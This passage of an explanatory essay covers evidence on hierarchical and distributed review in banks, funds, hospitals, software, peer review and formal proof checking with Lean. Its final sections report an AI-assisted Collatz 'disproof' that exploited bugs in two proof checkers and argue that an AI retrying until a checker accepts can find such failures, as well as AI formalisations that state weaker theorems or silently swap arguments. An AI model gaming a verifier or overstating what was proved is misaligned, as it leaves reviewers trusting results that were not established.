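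Distant approvers may have been right to discount opinions they couldn't interpret, so this evidence doesn't show that they made worse decisions. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels. But Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes those outcomes hard to interpret, and the files didn't include rejected applications.

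### An extra manager in the branch

Comparing the same branch before and after a change of structure gives better evidence about the quality of decisions. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, studied a state-owned Indian bank that reorganised about 500 of its roughly 2,000 branches between 1999 and 2006. A branch gained a layer of management if its deposits and loans stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, and lost one if they stayed below it.

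The new manager could approve larger loans than anyone already in the branch. To compare similar loans, Skrastins and Vig looked at first-time personal borrowers with loans below 500,000 rupees (about $11,000), which a junior manager could approve both before and after the change. After the change, however, the junior manager had another superior in the branch who could overrule the decision. The researchers compared changes in each reorganised branch with changes over the same period in branches that kept their structure, so that a national fall in demand, for example, would cancel out. Comparing only branches in the same district gave similar results.

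| | Average across branches | Effect of one more layer |
|---|---|---|
| New lending per quarter | 1.18 million rupees | 9.9% lower |
| Size of a loan | 56,000 rupees | 5.4% lower |
| Share of lending 60 days late within a year | 4.2% | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Return on loans | 7.0% | 1.0 percentage point lower |
| Standard deviation of loan sizes | 57,600 rupees | 9.5% lower |

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a hierarchy accepts fewer but better projects. These branches also lent less, but their loans were worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the new manager did not have to read every small application. The results better fit Aghion and Tirole's argument that people who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. They also fit theories in which information is hard to pass on, and Skrastins and Vig don't claim to distinguish between these explanations.

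The last row of the table measures how much the branch knew. Head office set the interest rates, but branches could choose the size of a loan. If a lender knows only what is on the application form, two people with identical forms should get the same amount. A lender who has learned more about them might lend more to one than to the other, so a narrower range of loan sizes suggests less information. Smaller loans would narrow the range even if the branch knew just as much, but another measure, based on proportional differences between loans with similar collateral and length, also fell by about 5 per cent.

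For larger loans, the reorganisation brought the decision closer to the borrower. Previously, the branch had to post the file to a regional or higher office, and a decision took about two months instead of ten days. After gaining a layer, a branch was about a fifth more likely to make at least one such loan in a quarter, and the amounts became less uniform, so it is hard to argue that the upgraded branches had just become worse at lending. But these gains were too small to make up for the losses on small loans, and returns on all personal loans together fell by 0.4 percentage points.

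The new manager's unfamiliarity with the branch doesn't explain the results either, because replacing a manager without changing the structure had no such effect. The damage also grew with the number of layers. Returns fell by 0.8 percentage points when a branch went from the simplest structure to the middle one, and by 1.7 points from the middle one to the most layered.

Nearly all the evidence comes from branches that gained a layer. Those that lost one did not clearly improve. Skrastins and Vig suggest that the bank was slow to move surplus staff, and they found some signs of improvement where a nearby branch was growing and could take those staff. Branches that gained a layer had, by definition, been doing a lot of business, and growth may itself bring in customers who are harder to judge. Two findings count against this explanation. Lending and late payments had not begun to diverge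 before the change, and the results held when the researchers allowed each branch its own trend.

An extra layer did less harm where corruption was common. In a survey, the share of people who had paid a bribe for banking services ranged from 1.2 per cent in West Bengal to 39.2 per cent in Bihar, and most of the bribes were for loans. The estimates imply that another layer would lower returns by 2.3 percentage points at West Bengal's level of corruption and raise them by 1.2 points at Bihar's. The states differ in many other ways, but it makes sense that supervision is worth more when the person with local knowledge may be taking bribes.

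The reorganisation may still have been good for the bank as a whole. Regional offices had fewer large loans to review, the bank opened branches in 43 districts where it had none, and its profits rose. Skrastins and Vig make no causal claim about this because they had no comparable bank that kept its old structure.

### Good investments that a fund missed

A bank can count the bad loans it made, but it rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An investment fund's rejections are easier to check, because a stock's later price is public whether or not the fund bought it. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used this to test Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on 609 American mutual funds, which made more than 150,000 decisions to buy stocks between late 2004 and early 2007.

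Csaszar classified the funds from descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. Of these funds, 324 had a single manager each. In 233, several managers decided together, which he treated as a hierarchy because everyone had to agree. In the other 52, each manager invested a separate share of the money, which he treated as a polyarchy. When a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they had to agree. A second person classified the same funds and agreed with him on 96 per cent.

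Csaszar measured mistakes by comparing each fund with random choices from the stocks it had recently held. Suppose a fund could choose among six stocks that later returned −5, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 per cent, and it bought the ones that returned −2, −1 and 4. Its bad purchases lost 3 points, and it missed gains of 4 points on the stocks it left. Picking three at random would, on average, lose 4 points and miss 4. The fund did better than chance on false acceptances and no better on false rejections. For the real funds, he drew 100,000 random portfolios with the same number of stocks and expressed the difference between the fund's mistakes and theirs in standard deviations. In the table, zero means as good as chance and a higher score means larger mistakes.

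| | Stocks bought per quarter | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers must agree | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Managers invest separately | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

As predicted, funds whose managers had to agree did better on false acceptances and worse on false rejections than funds whose managers invested separately. Funds with one manager fell in between, but they did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the funds that required agreement. Csaszar estimates that improving the false-rejection score by 0.15 would raise an annual return of 10 per cent to 11.3 per cent. The funds with separate managers gained nothing overall, however, because their false-acceptance scores were worse by about as much. Structure explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in either score, which is unsurprising given how hard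 stock prices are to predict.

The scores could also have another explanation. Managers who invest separately may just prefer more volatile stocks, perhaps because no cautious colleague has to agree. Each fund is compared with random portfolios of the same size, so every extra losing stock it buys takes the place of a winner. A fund can therefore be worse than chance on one score and better on the other only if it picks stocks with larger gains and losses. In the example, buying the stocks that returned −5, 3 and 4 per cent would lose 5 points but miss only 1 point of gains. Csaszar adjusted for how strongly each fund moved with the market, but not for other kinds of volatility.

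The number of stocks bought also fits the model, but several people who each fill their own portfolio will probably buy more stocks in total, even if each is very selective. Structure had no detectable effect on mistakes in selling. Fund managers told Csaszar that selling was largely automatic, so there may have been little joint judgement for structure to affect.

The study records each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, so it can't show what happens when a fund changes its structure. It also provides little evidence on whether a better structure can reduce both mistakes at once, because in total these funds did about as well as random choice whatever their structure.

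Other research does find differences in overall performance. Massa and Zhang (2017) found in *Effects of Team Hierarchies on Bond Investing* that bond funds with more layers of management invested less in local companies, followed the market more closely and earned lower returns. This resembles the Indian results, since personal knowledge should be most useful for investing in local companies. According to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*, Patel, Sarkissian and Xia found that funds run by more equal teams earned more and picked securities better than funds run by hierarchical teams. An equal team isn't necessarily a polyarchy, though, because its members may all have to agree. Skrastins and Vig cite work by Qian and colleagues in which banks had better information when one person, rather than a committee, approved a loan.

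### From whole cases to single pages

In both banks, the person at the bottom could investigate the whole case. The extra layers separated that person from the decision, but no one split the assessment of the borrower into parts. These studies therefore do not test for composition errors like the one with the two valves. The losses could be larger in a divided review, where no one at the bottom has an overall impression to pass on.

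The Indian managers also had different motives from AI reviewers. They hoped for promotion or a better posting, and they remained answerable for bad loans for up to about three years after leaving a branch. Even so, the loans got worse when the bank added a layer of approval. If this happened because junior managers stopped investigating, AI reviewers might not have the same problem, since they have no career that depends on who gets the final say. They probably would have it if the cause was that impressions are hard to communicate.

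The Argentine files suggest that a chief reviewer with a hundred short summaries is likely to rely on temperatures and pressures and give little weight to a remark that a page seems carelessly written, even when the remark is the better warning. Working with the same reviewers on many reports could help her learn whose remarks to take seriously. A record of how often each reviewer's past doubts proved justified could give her some of the same benefit. Such a record is easier to compile when the reviewer is an AI model, because the model can judge thousands of old cases with known outcomes.

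## Records of distributed expert work in medicine, software and science

In both banks, someone who knew the whole case wrote the first report on it. Hospital care is more divided. The doctor who admits a child in the afternoon goes home in the evening, and a colleague who has never met the child takes over with a page of notes and a few minutes' conversation. If the first doctor leaves a drug allergy out of both, the night doctor starts without that information and is unlikely to pass it on in the morning.

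### Handing over a patient

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested whether better handoffs reduce harm. They worked with nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada that train residents, who are qualified doctors learning a specialty. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the new handoff, and counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count.

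The residents learned to cover the five things I-PASS stands for: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions, what might go wrong and what to do about it, and a synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. The people who redrew each other's pictures in Bartlett's experiment had no such step, so they couldn't discover that their drawings of an owl were turning into drawings of a cat.

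Research nurses looked for errors by reviewing the records of every patient on the ward and collecting reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment that did not involve an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
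| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Overall, errors fell by 23 per cent and harmful errors by 30 per cent. Spoken handoffs took about 2.5 minutes per patient, almost the same as before, so residents were conveying more in the same time. Harm without an error, shown in the third row, hardly fell, though it should have if the patients in the second period had just been easier to treat.

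Medication errors made up about half of the total at the start, and their small drop could easily be due to chance. That makes some sense, since a doctor can write down the wrong dose however well she knows the patient. Missing information seems more likely to cause a wrong diagnosis, and diagnostic errors fell by more than a third.

The study has no control group, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. The hospitals introduced training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign along with the five-part format, so nobody can say which helped. One hospital, where errors fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, contributed a good deal to the result. Without it, the overall reduction would have been 17 per cent. At three of the nine hospitals, the error rate did not change significantly, although handoffs had improved there too.

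In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that surgical teams were still writing better handoffs 18 months after learning the I-PASS method. They found no significant difference in readmissions or urinary infections, but these have so many other causes that a real benefit could be hard to detect. The evidence is strong that people can learn to hand over more information without taking longer, and fairly good that this prevents errors.

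### Two people who screen the same abstracts

Medical researchers who review the evidence on a treatment start by searching databases, which may return 10,000 articles. They read each abstract to decide whether to get the full article. Most organisations that publish these reviews recommend that two people do this independently.

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured the effect of adding a second screener. They gave 280 online volunteers 100 abstracts each, on a drug treatment or a public health topic, and compared the 24,942 decisions with those in two published reviews. A single screener kept 86.6 per cent of the relevant studies and discarded 79.2 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Two screeners kept 97.5 per cent of the relevant studies but discarded only 68.7 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

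This is a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because an abstract survives if either person wants to keep it. If 100 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, the results come to:

| | One screener | Two screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed | 13 | 3 |
| Irrelevant abstracts kept | 2,060 | 3,100 |

Finding about 11 more studies therefore means checking more than 1,000 extra irrelevant articles. Researchers accept this because somebody will read a wrongly included article in full and throw it out, but nobody looks again at an abstract that both screeners discarded.

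The second screener was nearly as useful as an independent one would have been. Both screeners missed the same 2.5 per cent of relevant studies, compared with 1.8 per cent if their errors had been independent. Their errors overlapped more on irrelevant abstracts, presumably because some abstracts look relevant to almost everyone. At least one screener in each pair wrongly kept 31 per cent of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 37 per cent if their errors had been independent.

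Most of the volunteers were probably less skilled than professional reviewers, and so had more need of a second screener. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) compared single with double screening in four earlier evaluations. Experienced reviewers working alone missed a median of 3 per cent of studies, and less experienced ones missed 13 per cent. The second figure is based on three people, and individual screenings missed between 0 and 58 per cent. Missing a few studies may not matter much if the others agree. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one evaluation in which single screening left the conclusions unchanged and another in which it changed them substantially in three of six cases.

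Adding people doesn't make up for poor training. For a 2026 review of treatments for social anxiety, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a volunteer crowd screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 studies that the review team judged eligible. The team thought the crowd missed the other 14 partly because its training included only five practice records, too few to show the range of eligible studies. Every volunteer had taken the same training, so they probably had the same gaps.

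### Double-checking medicines

Children's hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of one hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The observers noted how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who didn't have that information later compared the doses with the patients' records.

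Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses carried out nearly all of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent of the doses, were independent. Westbrook and colleagues classed the check as primed in 92.5 per cent of cases, meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence her. A nurse might say "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" instead of letting her colleague work out the dose.

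These checks had no detectable benefit. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check than without, but the margin of error runs from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The range is wide because only 231 doses had no check or an incomplete one, so a useful effect is still possible. The study had only 36 independent checks, too few to judge whether they work. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

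Where the rules didn't require a second check, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. This may be because a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so her colleague looks at the right thing, much as in escalation. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate the two explanations.

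A check can also miss the step that went wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have stopped at that point. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the mistake. In the other 15 they apparently never discussed the step.

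Most of the evidence on double-checking medication is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality, and just three were randomised. Gartlehner's volunteers each screened abstracts alone at a computer, whereas two nurses checking medication stand next to each other and talk. Requiring independent checks won't produce them if the working arrangements make it natural to share the answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* adds that interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a free colleague also hinder double-checking, and that a record of a completed check doesn't show that it was independent.

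### Software built in several places

Programmers also divide their work, and their parts have to fit together exactly. Herbsleb and Grinter, then at Bell Laboratories, followed a project split across several sites and found that integration, when the teams combined their parts, was the hardest stage. They blamed the loss of informal communication. People in the same building learn over coffee that a colleague has changed something, and nobody had planned a replacement for those conversations.

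*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) combined a survey with a company's log of every change to its software. A change that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as a similar change at a single site. An earlier version, *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (2001), found that cross-site work also needed more people. This may explain much of the delay, because each extra person has other work to finish first and needs the change explained to them.

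Two later studies of Microsoft's Windows Vista seem to conflict on whether such divisions also cause faults. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure On Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tried to predict which of Vista's program files would fail after release from facts about the organisation, such as how many engineers had worked on a file, how many of them had since left, and how widely the work was spread across departments. About 86 per cent of the files they flagged proved failure-prone, and they flagged 84 per cent of all the failure-prone files. The usual measures, such as how complicated the code was or how often it had changed, predicted failures less well.

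Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, compared Windows Vista files written mainly in one place with files whose developers worked far apart. They found hardly any difference in failures, and the difference shrank further when they accounted for the number of developers.

The results are compatible because one study measured distance on an organisation chart and the other measured it on a map. Four engineers split between Seattle and Hyderabad are close on the chart if they report to the same manager, while four who share a corridor are far apart on it if they belong to different departments. At Microsoft, people at different sites often shared managers, tools and schedules, which probably removed much of the harm that physical distance does elsewhere.

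Herbsleb and Mockus also measured a different outcome from Bird and colleagues, time rather than failures. A team that is careful about quality may respond to poor communication by taking longer, in which case distance would show up as delay rather than faults.

Having more people involved was associated with longer delays at the first company and more failures at Microsoft. At Microsoft, allowing for the number of people removed most of the already small effect of distance. This doesn't prove that adding engineers causes faults, since managers send more engineers to the files that are giving trouble. Nagappan and colleagues showed that organisational facts predict failures well, but not that reorganising the staff would prevent them. Even so, the coordination problem may remain when a review is split among AI agents, although they have no location.

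### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers of scientific papers don't find out that they were wrong in the way a doctor can find out that a dose was wrong or a programmer that code has crashed. But a conference can test whether a different set of reviewers would have decided differently. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in artificial intelligence, tried this in 2014 and 2021.

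In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Each committee had its own reviewers, several per paper, and neither knew the other's decision. Of the 166 papers that went through both:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

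The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 per cent. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39 per cent. Each committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted.

If every paper has a right verdict, one committee or the other misjudged each of those 43 papers, so their average error rate was at least 13 per cent. It could be much higher, because disagreement reveals only the mistakes that the committees didn't share. Both may have rejected the same excellent but unfashionable paper, for example.

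In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence re-examined the experiment and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores did not correlate with later citations for accepted papers, but they did for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, but this pattern would also explain why, in the table, the committees agreed on most rejections and only half of acceptances.

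The 2021 experiment was larger and produced nearly the same result, although the conference had grown several times over. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and Wortman Vaughan (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Their analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary. This would happen if reviewers agreed on which papers are weak but not on how to rank the strong ones, because they would then have to reject more of the strong papers without agreeing on which are better.

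Assigning more reviewers to each paper would reduce the variation in verdicts that comes from who happens to review it, but wouldn't settle what the verdict ought to be. One reviewer may value a surprising idea with thin evidence and another a careful test of a familiar idea, and averaging their scores gives a compromise between two standards. Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove the subjective element. If the judgement were split into originality, clarity and correctness, reviewers would still disagree about how much each should count.

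### The Kepler conjecture

In mathematics, people agree on what counts as a correct step, but a proof can have too many steps for anyone to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It had around 300 pages of text and relied on large computer calculations to rule out thousands of possible arrangements.

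The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to a proof that relied on computer calculations. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all of the calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the paper in 2005. Even expert reviewers with an unusual amount of time could not combine their partial checks into a definite verdict.

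Hales had already begun a project to have a computer check the whole proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a small, fixed set of logical rules. The team rewrote the proof as a long series of small statements, and different people wrote machine-readable proofs of them. Nobody had to trust these contributors or understand how their part fitted into the rest, because the checker would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

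The work finished in 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors described it in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). The main text of the proof established a statement of this form:

```
if   a long list of inequalities is true
and  a list of possible arrangements is complete
then the Kepler conjecture is true
```

Computers checked the inequalities separately, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Another group proved that the list of arrangements was complete, but in a different proof checker, so someone had to translate that statement by hand from one system to the other. Within each system, a program checked how the parts fit together, but this one translation depended on people comparing the two statements and agreeing that they meant the same thing.

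### What a proof checker removes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an AI model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. An ordinary error in one part of the work spoiled three results because they were connected.

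About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, however plausible it looked. It also prevents lost context within a proof, because anyone who applies a result has to prove that its conditions are met. If a theorem holds only for positive numbers, they have to prove that their number is positive. Lean also checks the step that joins the parts, so 100 correct lemmas can't lead to a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. In the earlier bound on total error, c and d both fall practically to zero for the statement that Lean has checked.

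Lean is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with help from AI. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that another programmer had written in a different language. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof was built in a way that got past both.

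An honest mistake would hardly ever have triggered both bugs in one proof. But an AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its proof can search for the rare case where both checkers fail. An author who revises a report until it passes has the same effect. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed the week before. If both checkers had been up to date, at least one would have rejected the proof.

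The Lean developers corrected the kernel within hours of a report that reduced the problem to a short example, and then added more redundancy. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that users can run on the same proof. One comes with a proof, written by Anthropic's Claude under close human supervision, that its checking method can never accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, but some trust is still needed because the proof assumes that its underlying set theory is consistent. A second version of this checker, translated into another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs the first. These checkers come closer to independent reviewers than any panel of people or AI models in the earlier experiments, because their designers chose the differences between them to cover particular kinds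 of failure.

### What people still have to judge

Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can't check whether the statement is the one somebody intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include zero. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

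That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A slip that weakens a statement is more dangerous, because the weaker version is still true and may be much easier to prove. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena counts about 38 cases among 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 per cent, where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily have assumed so.

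The same thing happens without any AI company involved. *The Footprint Moved* describes a test that the website Artificial Wasteland ran on its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, and much more quickly than they could referee the proof. The comparison becomes hard when the definitions are long. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. A reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those for the most exotic groups. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If one of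 the groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning wouldn't catch an extra entry that doesn't belong, because every real group would still be on the list.

A machine-checked proof also doesn't certify the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system asked to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if it has silently replaced a faulty argument with a different one. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem is proved either way, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that the result is correct,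 although they describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible. They also say that many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's later release differ. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know that the theorem is true, but they may learn a wrong method from the text if they want to adapt it to another problem.

Even checking a proof by computer sometimes takes hardware that few people have. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, is 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it on his own machine, and declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores.

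An engineer could use Lean on part of the chemical plant report. If she defined "safe" to mean that each valve's flow fits the vent pipe, Lean would accept a valid proof that the plant is safe. If she instead required the combined flow to fit, she would be unable to prove the plant safe and would discover the problem. The reviewers would have to check only one definition instead of 100 pages of reasoning, but they would have to think of the fire in which both valves open at once.
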